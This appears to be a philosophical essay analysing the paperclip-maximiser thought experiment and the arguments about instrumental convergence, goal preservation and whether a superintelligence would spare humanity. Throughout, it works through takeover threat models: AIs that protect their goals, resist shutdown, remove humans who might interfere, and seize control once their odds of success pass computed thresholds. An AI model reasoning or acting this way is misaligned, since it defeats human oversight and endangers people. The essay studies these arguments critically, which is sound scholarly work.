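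Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more direct attack on coherence, arguing that a mind with one rigid goal could not be very intelligent in the real world. Living things have evolved many partial guides to action. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, does not have to wait for the poison to kill it. These guides often conflict, which stops any one of them from leading to extremes, and they direct attention to what is relevant. A mind without them runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter. If an AI wanted to write the best possible 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would have

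10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

candidates to evaluate, far more than any computer could. Heylighen thinks that eliminating every obstacle to making paperclips would be just as hopeless. The AI would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and so on without end, and every solution could cause new problems, as when it replaces wood with metal to stop termites and the metal rusts.

This calculation rules out a machine that examines every possibility, but the maximiser that Arbital defines doesn't have to do that. Deep Blue had only one goal and beat Kasparov without being able to examine every possible continuation of a chess game. Heylighen would say that the short cuts used in chess do not work elsewhere, and that language models avoid the frame problem because they learn what is relevant from human writing, along with human values. That may be true of language models, but a sense of what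 is relevant to a task differs from a sense of what is right. For example, a burglar and the detective trying to catch him will agree about which windows, alarms and neighbours matter.

Heylighen also says that a language model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest feeding human flesh into the factory, because everything it has read makes the idea so implausible. This prediction concerns an AI that learned many values from people. Even if the prediction is right, the stipulated AI, which has only one value, would still be possible.

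### Why an agent would protect its goal

An AI's stipulated goal could change over time, but Bostrom expects the AI to protect it, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already has. He thinks keeping the goal may matter even more to software agents than survival in the usual sense, because a copy of the agent can continue to pursue it.

The same reasoning sometimes favours changing the goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser gives up its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

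In one of Bostrom's less dramatic exceptions, an agent that others don't trust might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let them verify this, so that they will make deals with it. People sometimes knowingly change their final goals too. Those who decide to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. The usual paperclip story leaves out these possibilities, so a claim that the AI would keep its goal "whatever happens" is too strong.

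Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge Bostrom's basic argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on the first kind of rationality, which, they say, does not forbid an agent to drop its goal. On their view, the agent can take all the means the goal requires while it has the goal, and it no longer has any reason to take them once it has dropped the goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

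A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to the paper, she is never irrational, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to achieving it.

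Who is right seems to depend on what kind of goal Marian has. A smoker who wants a cigarette this evening might happily take a pill that removed the craving, since there would then be nothing to satisfy. A father who wants his children to be safe would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them, because taking it would put them in more danger. Unlike the smoker, the father wants something that does not depend on his continuing to want it.

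Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference mathematically. Let V₀ be the agent's present way of valuing outcomes, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be whatever values it will have later. An agent like the father maximises

V₀(today) + V₀(tomorrow) + V₀(the next day) + …

Another possible agent uses the values that it will have on each day:

V₀(today) + V₁(tomorrow) + V₂(the next day) + …

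The first agent resists changes that would make it worse at achieving what it values now. The second would like to change its goal at once to something very easy, such as wanting there to be at least one grain of sand, so that it could get a high score every day. Neither agent, therefore, is indifferent between keeping and changing its goal.

If an author stipulates that the AI always judges the future by its present standard, the number of paperclips, the timing problem does not arise, because letting the goal lapse would mean fewer paperclips and so a worse future by that standard. Southan and colleagues are still right that "it has a final goal" does not include this stipulation. In the LessWrong discussion, Southan explains that the paper is not a prediction that AIs will abandon their goals, and that there may be other reasons to expect them not to. An author who needs the goal to last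 should therefore state the rule by which the AI evaluates the future, rather than assume that intelligence guarantees stability.

### What counts as a paperclip when the world looks different

Even an AI that protects its goal perfectly may have to reinterpret it. Any goal depends on some picture of what the world contains, and a superintelligence would presumably improve its picture. If its basic account of what exists changes, it may have to translate the goal into new terms. Bostrom mentions this problem in a footnote, citing a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

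Suppose an AI starts with a model in which the world consists of solid objects, and its utility function counts the objects labelled "paperclip". It then adopts a better theory in which there are only fields. Its utility function now refers to something missing from its model. Before it can compare plans, it has to decide which patterns in the fields count as paperclips.

People have faced small versions of this problem. In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that what everyone called jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A collector who wanted as much jade as possible then had to decide whether to keep collecting both. The original goal didn't settle this, because the collector had never distinguished the two.

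The argument for protecting goals is of little help to the AI here. The AI can refuse to switch to making staples because that would mean fewer paperclips. But if two translations of its goal agree about every paperclip it has seen and disagree only about new cases, it cannot judge which would lead to more paperclips without already using one of them.

The choice could matter greatly to humans. Petersen asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it would snap when used, or if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people are being turned into paperclips. The AI has a reason to keep paper and people around if a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper together, but not if any piece of wire of the right shape counts. An author can avoid the ambiguity by specifying the object precisely or by stating how the AI translates its goal.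 Otherwise, two readers can accept the same stipulation but imagine machines that would treat humans very differently.

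## Does harm to humans follow from the stipulated goal?

A paperclip maximiser that never changed its goal could still be harmless, because it would harm people only if doing so led to more paperclips than its other options. An argument that it would cause harm therefore needs premises about the machine's abilities and situation as well as its goal.

### From paperclips to people

The derivation comes from Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and from Bostrom, who developed the idea in 2012. Neither argument assumes that an AI wants to dominate. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares the reasoning to what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, in which an end makes certain conditions necessary. For example, a saw has to be hard if it is going to cut wood. Fourie adds that what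 an AI's end requires also depends on the AI's environment and on how far ahead it pursues that end.

| Step | What it needs besides the goal |
|---|---|
| The AI has a reason to survive | It can do more for paperclips while it is running |
| It has a reason to gain more resources | The goal has no upper limit |
| It has a reason to seize resources that others use | Seizing them is cheap, and no serious rival can stop it |
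| It has a reason to remove humans | They might interfere, or they occupy or consist of something it can use |
| It acts on these reasons | Nothing else it wants weighs against the harm |

An AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible already meets two of these conditions. "As many as possible" sets no upper limit, and "only" means that nothing else it wants weighs against harm. The other conditions concern its abilities and situation, which the goal does not specify.

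It is less obvious why a superintelligence would seek unlimited resources than why it would seek to survive. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no society to impress would not necessarily stop at a modest level, even though people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status, friends and influence. Extra matter and energy could run the machine faster and for longer, or build backups and defences. Mature technology would also make resources very easy to obtain, and a single self-copying spacecraft would be enough to begin settling much of the observable universe. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about what happened on its home planet would have reason to collect the rest, because it could use the surplus to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it.

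Caring less about the distant future would not necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose that launching one more spacecraft in the far future uses 1 unit of resources and soon brings in 3. If the AI values everything at that date a thousand times less than it would today, it counts the unit used as 0.001 and the 3 gained as 0.003, so the launch is still worthwhile.

Bostrom limits the claim in several ways. An AI without efficient technology for gathering and converting resources may not benefit from expanding. If competitors have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may have nothing to colonise. An AI that can't rule out other superintelligences has to consider how they would respond, and Bostrom says we do not fully understand what it would then have reason to do. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its best plan would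 then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

Humans enter the derivation only at the end. Bostrom writes in a footnote that they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". People are physical resources, but they are not worth much as raw material. An adult contains about four grams of iron, so all the iron in eight billion people is roughly 30,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in less than ten minutes. People would matter to the AI mainly because they might switch it off, and because they need land, energy and clean air that it could use for something else. The AI could still kill people for their iron if taking it required no resources and carried no risk, since it has no other reason to leave the iron where it is.

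Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the inference to harm depends on the AI having no other wants. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The paperclip AI has no such scruples because its author stipulated that it wants only paperclips. We cannot assume the same of "almost any AI", since many goals include some care for humans.

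### The AI that wants only 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues in another footnote that putting an upper limit on the goal may not remove the danger. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could finish in a minute, then use further resources to check that it really had made 32 and that they met the specification. It could then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

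Suppose that the AI's utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and that when it finishes, it thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that something is wrong. If each round of checks and repairs halves this chance, ten rounds will reduce it to about one in ten million. The chance never reaches zero, so the AI always has a tiny reason to do another round.

The argument requires that checking uses up nothing the AI values. If each round reduced its utility by a millionth of a unit, the AI would stop after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.0000008. Harming people to get resources for more checks is also a much bigger step than running the checks. An AI that was already almost certain of success would be foolish to risk a one in a million chance of losing its paperclips in a fight if all it could gain was to remove a doubt of one in ten million. The footnote shows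 that a limited goal does not guarantee limited activity, but not that an AI with such a goal would attack anyone.

### How good do the AI's chances have to be?

The following example uses invented figures. An AI can either cooperate with humans, which will certainly yield 10⁹ paperclips, or try to seize control of the world. If it succeeds, it will make 10¹⁵ paperclips, and if it fails, it will make none. Let p be its chance of success.

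If its utility is simply the number of paperclips, seizing control is better when

p × 10¹⁵ > 10⁹

which means that p must exceed one in a million. Now suppose that its utility stops rising at 10⁹, so that further paperclips are worth nothing to it. The comparison becomes

p × 10⁹ > 10⁹

and this is false for every p below 1. The AI will cooperate even if it has a 99.9% chance of winning.

Between these cases are goals that have no upper limit but give less and less weight to additional paperclips:

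| How utility depends on the number of paperclips | Chance of success above which the AI seizes control |
|---|---|
| Equal to the number | One in a million |
| Square root of the number | One in a thousand |
| One point for each factor of ten, and none for no paperclips | 60% |
| Equal to the number up to 10⁹, then flat | Never |

All four AIs want paperclips and have the same abilities and options. Replacing the paperclips with staples would not change any figure in the table. Whether the AI turns on humans depends on the shape of its goal and its chances of success, as well as on what the goal is about.

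The first row also shows why it is not very reassuring that humans would probably defeat the AI, since this AI will try to seize control even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. That threshold is so low only because I assumed that seizing control would yield a million times as many paperclips as cooperating. If it would only double the number of paperclips, even this AI would need a better than even chance.

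The capped AI is peaceful partly because cooperation is certain to succeed. If there were a 1% chance that humans would switch it off before it made anything, it would prefer to seize control whenever the attempt had more than a 99% chance of success. An author who relies on a cap therefore has to say how likely cooperation is to succeed for the AI.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

The paperclip example concerns one goal, but defenders usually want to make a claim about most goals. They need instrumental convergence for this. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known theorem about instrumental convergence, which Thorstad sets out and criticises.

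Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. A state gives the agent power if it can expect to do well from there, whatever its rewards turn out to be:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent gets by acting optimally from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The expectation is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor at the front keeps the result finite.

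Turner and colleagues determine what holds for "most" reward functions by rearranging the rewards among the states in every possible way. They proved that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most of these rearrangements. They also proved that moving into the larger of two separate regions tends to be optimal in the same sense.

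A simplified case shows why this seems to matter for shutdown. A very patient agent can either let itself be switched off, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them and a state in the room does in the other four, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under two-thirds of the possible goals. If the room had nine states, the proportion would be 90%.

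Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. "Power" in their theorem means the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent may seek power in order to save the whales, for example. An agent can also avoid being switched off without trying to disempower anyone.

Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room still has two, 90% of the rearrangements favour Dreamland. A defender could accept that most agents would go there, but then we could make them safe by telling them about it. A defender could more naturally reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between 18 ways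 of counting sheep and being switched off, but would then have to give up the counting method that produced the worrying result. How many goals favour survival depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

The third objection is that the ways a goal's values could be rearranged are little evidence of what an agent with that goal will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who prefers robbing her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, designers do not choose an AI's values by shuffling rewards.

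These objections matter only for the move from paperclips to goals in general. They don't affect the conditional about paperclips, because when an author has stipulated the goal, there is nothing to rearrange, and we can compare the AI's options directly, as in the example with 10⁹ and 10¹⁵.

### Gallow on random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random and asks what it would then be likely to do. Gallow first distinguishes the claim that having something would help an agent from the claim that trying to get it would be rational. People often conflate the two, but the first can be true when the second is false. A billion dollars would help Gallow pursue many ends, but trying to become a billionaire would take a lot of time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk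 as soon as possible should not develop advanced technology first.

Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, maximises expected utility. We know nothing about its desires except that

- we expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well on average;
- a world is as likely to fall short of that average by a given amount as to exceed it by the same amount;
- learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about the others.

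Gallow proves that under these conditions, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to acquire vast resources and the other is to dance.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If the desires also follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. To measure this, Gallow squares the probability of each outcome, adds the squares and takes the square root. An option with one certain outcome scores 1, one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and one with ten equally likely outcomes scores about 0.32. An option with many possible outcomes usually includes some that Sia likes and some that it dislikes. These average out, so the option is rarely the best or the worst. The effect can be fairly small: in one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three options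 with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

It isn't clear that this bias makes an attack on humans more likely. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them could have many outcomes, depending on how they responded.

Gallow finds that Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires and towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Sia will wait on the first day unless it likes the first prize best, so if every prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of waiting. Defenders of instrumental convergence may find this encouraging, because power often brings more choices. But Gallow points out that Sia could also have a bias towards Russian roulette. If a safe option ends the game, while each round Sia survives gives it another choice, playing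 leads to more possible choices even though it may kill Sia. A choice that is more likely than another may also still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that more control over the future would be valuable for most random goals, so most agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that it was unclear what would happen in that decision, but that the proof covered any two complete plans, provided Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. They could both be right. Suppose 99 plans begin with gaining power and one does not. Sia could be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair and still have a 99% chance of choosing a plan that begins with gaining power. But real attempts to gain power can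 fail, and there is usually more than one plan that doesn't begin that way.

Two of Gallow's assumptions fit the usual stories badly. The first is that we can't infer how much Sia values one world from how much it values another. But an AI that values a world with a million paperclips will surely value a world with a million and one about as much. The second is that Sia can care about how an outcome comes about, so an AI that calculates pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to eliminate humanity. A pure paperclip maximiser can't have this preference, since it cares only about the number of paperclips. Gallow's results therefore show that ignorance of an AI's goals is a poor basis for predicting catastrophe, but not that a paperclip maximiser would be safe.

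### What does it take to promote a goal?

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Sharadin, examines the step from having a goal to having a reason to act. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it *promotes* one of its goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" means in that premise.

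The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to ask "more likely than what?" It can't always be "more likely than if the agent did nothing". Suppose a job applicant will certainly get the job by doing nothing and will lose it by sending so much as a polite reminder. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote the goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is always to compare one action with another:

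Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if P(G given X) > P(G given Y)

How worrying the conclusion is depends on which alternatives are being compared. Cooking and eating people rather than poison will promote almost any goal Brett has, but that gives us reason to fear him only if he is likely to face a choice between those two meals. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an AI will seldom have to choose between these extremes. Sharadin suggests that we could avoid the situation by giving every agent a basic income. It would be much more alarming if acquiring extreme resources rather than *moderate* ones promoted almost any goal, but Sharadin argues that this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would be worse off with the million.

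On the main alternative account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Acquiring resources will usually fail this test unless the goal itself concerns resources. For example, if a person's goal is to chew gum, gaining another dollar does not make the world match that goal more closely. This account seems less useful for predicting what an AI will do. A paperclip maximiser that buys a tonne of steel has no more paperclips, so on this view it has not yet promoted its goal. It will still buy the steel if it expects to make paperclips from it. Sharadin notes that supporters usually combine this account with one based on probability.

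The gum example also applies less well to Bostrom's AI than to people. A person with a dollar can ignore the tiny chance that the shop will close early or the coin will fall down a drain, but the AI whose goal is 32 paperclips cannot ignore such doubts, because it has no other use for its time. If extreme wealth raised its chance of success by one part in a trillion and getting it had no drawbacks, the AI would have a reason to get it.

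Making paperclips and computing digits of pi are what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that defenders have not shown that most of a superintelligence's possible goals would be open-ended. Sharadin adds that even for an open-ended goal, *pursuing* extreme resources may be worse than pursuing moderate ones, because it is harder and can fail in more devastating ways. For example, Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, but would prefer not to pursue them.

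For a paperclip maximiser, we have to adjust the definition, because "as many as possible" has no point at which the AI has achieved its goal. We can replace the probability of success with the expected number of paperclips, and then ask whether seizing control leads to a higher expected number than cooperating. In the earlier example, it does whenever p exceeds one in a million. Sharadin's argument therefore doesn't refute that conditional, but an author has to say what the AI could do instead of seizing control and how well that alternative would turn out.

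### Can options be ranked by power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of ways it can set the probabilities of the possible final outcomes. For example, someone who can set the probability that a door is open anywhere from 0 to 100% has more power over the door than someone who can only toss a coin to decide whether it is open.

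Like Gallow, Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility but has random goals. The assumptions are weaker in one respect, since they allow an agent's values for different outcomes to be related. They require only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of convergence, according to whether such an agent, choosing between two situations, is *at least as likely* to choose the one with more power, *more likely* to choose it, or *almost certain* to choose it. Which grade applies depends on what "more power" means:

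| Situation X gives more power than situation Y because | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| X allows every result that Y allows, and others as well | More likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range of results in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| X allows a relabelled copy of Y's results, and others as well | At least as likely to choose X |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | More likely to choose X |

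These results support part of the usual derivation. A destroyed agent can bring about only one result, and it could have brought about much the same result by surviving and doing nothing. Survival therefore usually gives an agent more power in the sense of the second row. An agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain that kind of power. Money, energy and computing power may have a similar effect, although Tarsney admits that supposing they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

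Most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither option gives more power in any of these senses. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a 25% chance, leaving about 8.3% for each of the rest.

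An agent that is easy to please likes nine of the ten outcomes and hates the tenth. If it values the outcomes it likes at 1 and the other at 0, ruling out the bad one gives it an expected utility of 1, against about 0.92 for making one of the good ones more likely. An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome. It gets 0.25 by making that outcome more likely, but only about 0.11 by ruling out one of the others. If we don't know which sort of agent we are dealing with, we can't say which situation it will tend to choose, and calling one situation more powerful would not help.

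An AI that wants 32 paperclips and one that wants as many as possible have reasons to want different kinds of power. The first is easy to satisfy, since almost any future in which the 32 paperclips exist will do, and it mainly needs protection against the few futures in which they don't. The second values a billion paperclips so little compared with 10¹⁵ that it will give up a great deal of safety for a small chance of the larger number.

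Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than this, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, as the AI in the paperclip story is usually assumed to have. It may be relatively uninformative about AIs in a world like ours, with many powerful actors, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other good things.

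Even then, gaining power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so meek that each would go along with whatever another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. One person's gain in power becomes at least partly another's loss when people want different things and will not give way. The usual story meets this condition, since humans would resist an AI that wanted to turn their farmland into paperclip factories, but an author has to derive the conflict from the story's details.

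### Why a valid conditional is not a forecast

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that an argument for catastrophe has to establish: power would help agents with many different goals, such agents are likely to pursue it, and they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Hoping to be paid every month, as Thorstad does, is a modest way of pursuing power. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. The arguments for instrumental convergence mostly support the first claim, but a forecast of catastrophe needs the third. The paperclip conditional can establish the third claim, but only for one imaginary agent whose goal, odds and rewards the thought experiment's author has chosen.

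A forecast of harm needs much more than a stipulated goal, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad uses as a model, shows. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents that merely look good enough to use. The remaining premises are that some of these systems will seek power over humans, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. A stipulated goal helps support only the premise about seeking power, because it shows how an agent could have a reason to do so.

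*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by deriving an incentive without assuming anything about how likely different goals are. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent, whatever its goal, and relies on premises about the agent's persistence. But it concedes that we cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The AI whose utility stops rising at 10⁹ paperclips illustrates this. If there is a 1% chance that humans will switch it off, it has an incentive to remove them, but it will still cooperate if its attempt would have only a 95% chance of success.

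## How far does the conclusion depend on which goal is stipulated?

Replacing paperclips with staples barely tests the argument. Goals that sound nicer, or that mention people, test it better.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI with a preference for making things as simple as possible would end up loving humans, because we are such good simplifiers. The AI company xAI similarly plans to make its AI care as much as possible about truth and curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such proposals with the example of symmetry in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that loved symmetry would have better options than keeping us, even though human bodies have two matching sides and humans make a lot of car wheels. It could rearrange our atoms into something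 more symmetrical, or build factories that produced symmetrical objects faster. Even if its idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

The argument depends on which option yields more symmetry, not on how a person would feel about symmetry. It also assumes that the AI can build the better alternative, and a new AI might need people for years before it can. Once it can, an AI with no interest in people for their own sake would keep them only if nothing else served its goal better.

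### A small weight on human survival

Suppose instead that the AI wants paperclips but also cares a little whether humanity survives. Let v be the value it places on our survival, c the value of the paperclips it gives up by sparing us, and T the value of all the paperclips it could make if it used everything. It spares us when v > c. Dividing both sides by T gives

w > f

where w is the weight of our survival relative to everything else it could have, and f is the fraction of its resources that sparing us costs. (This assumes that paperclips are worth the same to it however many it already has.)

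People who expect a superintelligence to leave us alone often point out how small f would be. Imagine that the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and has to leave a gap so that sunlight can still reach the Earth. The Earth's radius r is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so the gap takes up

f = πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

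of the sphere, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. A weight of one part in a billion would be enough to save us.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he spent the money on an expensive cookie, his desire for the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

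The inequality supports Yudkowsky on this point. Suppose the AI could make 10¹⁵ paperclips with the Sun's whole output. Leaving the gap would mean making 450,000 fewer, so if it values humanity at 400,000 paperclips, it takes the sunlight. Giving it a thousand suns would make both f and w a thousand times smaller, so it would still take the sunlight. The size of the universe helps us only with a further premise, such as that the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people, or that it values each additional paperclip less than the one before. For example, an AI that scores one point for each factor of ten in the number of paperclips loses only about 0.0000000002 points by leaving the gap, however many paperclips it can make. Saying that an AI cares about us "slightly" does not specify which of these goals it has.

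How much the AI gives up by sparing us also depends on what sparing us involves. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep everyone's body going, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But f may be much larger than an estimate based on sunlight if the AI is in a hurry. Early on, the Earth's resources might be most of what it has. Suppose that sparing us would delay its expansion into space by a month, and that it values everything 5% less for each year it has to wait. It would then lose about 0.4% of everything, roughly nine million times as much as it would lose by giving up all the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

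### Would the AI care in the right way?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AIs could well be kind enough to make such small sacrifices. In an online exchange with Soares, he measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. People will kill a cow for meat but not for an arbitrarily small benefit, and Christiano thought that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weaker creatures. A millionth is more than 2,000 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Christiano understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a *trillionth*, and he found it odd to be so sure that AIs would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

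This may sound like anthropomorphism, but Christiano does not simply assume that AIs resemble us. Developers train models to imitate people, many of them kind, and reward the models for seeming kind. Such tiny amounts of kindness also cost so little that training would hardly select against them. And a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. If an AI had 100 preferences, and each independently had a 1% chance of including some concern for people, the chance that at least one did would be

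1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a messy collection of a hundred wants and argues that at least one of them will be open-ended, so the AI can always do a little better with a little more energy. That is enough to make it want a Dyson sphere. But an AI that also had a kind want would leave a gap in the sphere to let sunlight reach Earth, provided it cared more about being kind than about the energy it would lose through the gap.

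Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he thought this was only one of a great many ways the AI might use them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" would do. It might grant any wish, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold humans to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

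The AI's other preferences could also change how it cared for us. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to alter it. If it valued people as they are at 10 units and an altered version at 12, and altering them took resources it valued at 1 unit, it would alter them. So when w > f, the AI would rather keep us than lose us, but it might still alter us.

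Christiano answered that someone trying to help creatures will normally try something else if the creatures hate the help. On this view, an AI that wanted to be kind would not need a complete theory of human values to avoid doing things people consider as bad as death. Soares worried that people might instead approve of every small change and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them, though only to a probability of at least one in a thousand. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

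An AI could also spare only some people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) concludes that a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction is unlikely. If an AI cares only that the human species continues, keeping a few thousand people in a well-run reserve would satisfy that goal and would take far fewer resources than sparing everyone.

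Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one missing value can ruin the result. They imagine, but don't expect, an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so repeats the same perfect day forever. Carlsmith points out that some people, including some of Carlsmith's friends, would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If every such difference is disastrous once someone pursues their values to the limit, humans are "paperclippers" relative to one another. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. But anyone who says that slightly wrong values are fatal in an AI has to explain why they would not be fatal in a person with the same power.

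### When the AI is perfectly kind

Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) stipulates a superintelligence that has our interests at heart and fully respects the values we gave it. We accept that it is better than we are at moral reasoning. It knows that one of our highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings. But it discovers that bad experiences almost always outweigh good ones for living creatures, and that evolution has hidden this from them.

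The AI then notices that suffering is not simply the opposite of joy. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, and most people think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier. The AI infers that we value reducing suffering even more than creating happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if there were no more beings like us, and it "decides to act benevolently." We can't see that this would be best because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, the tendency to do almost anything to stay alive.

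Metzinger says that his scenario is not a prediction, and that a kind AI could be anti-natalist without killing anyone. Anti-natalists think it is bad to come into existence, and they usually say that people should stop having children. Even so, Metzinger expects that humans would declare war on such an AI at once.

As a demonstration that a kind goal does not guarantee our survival, the scenario seems successful. But benevolence alone does not lead to its conclusion. Suppose a life contains 70 units of joy and 30 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of joy. The life's value is then

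70 − 30k
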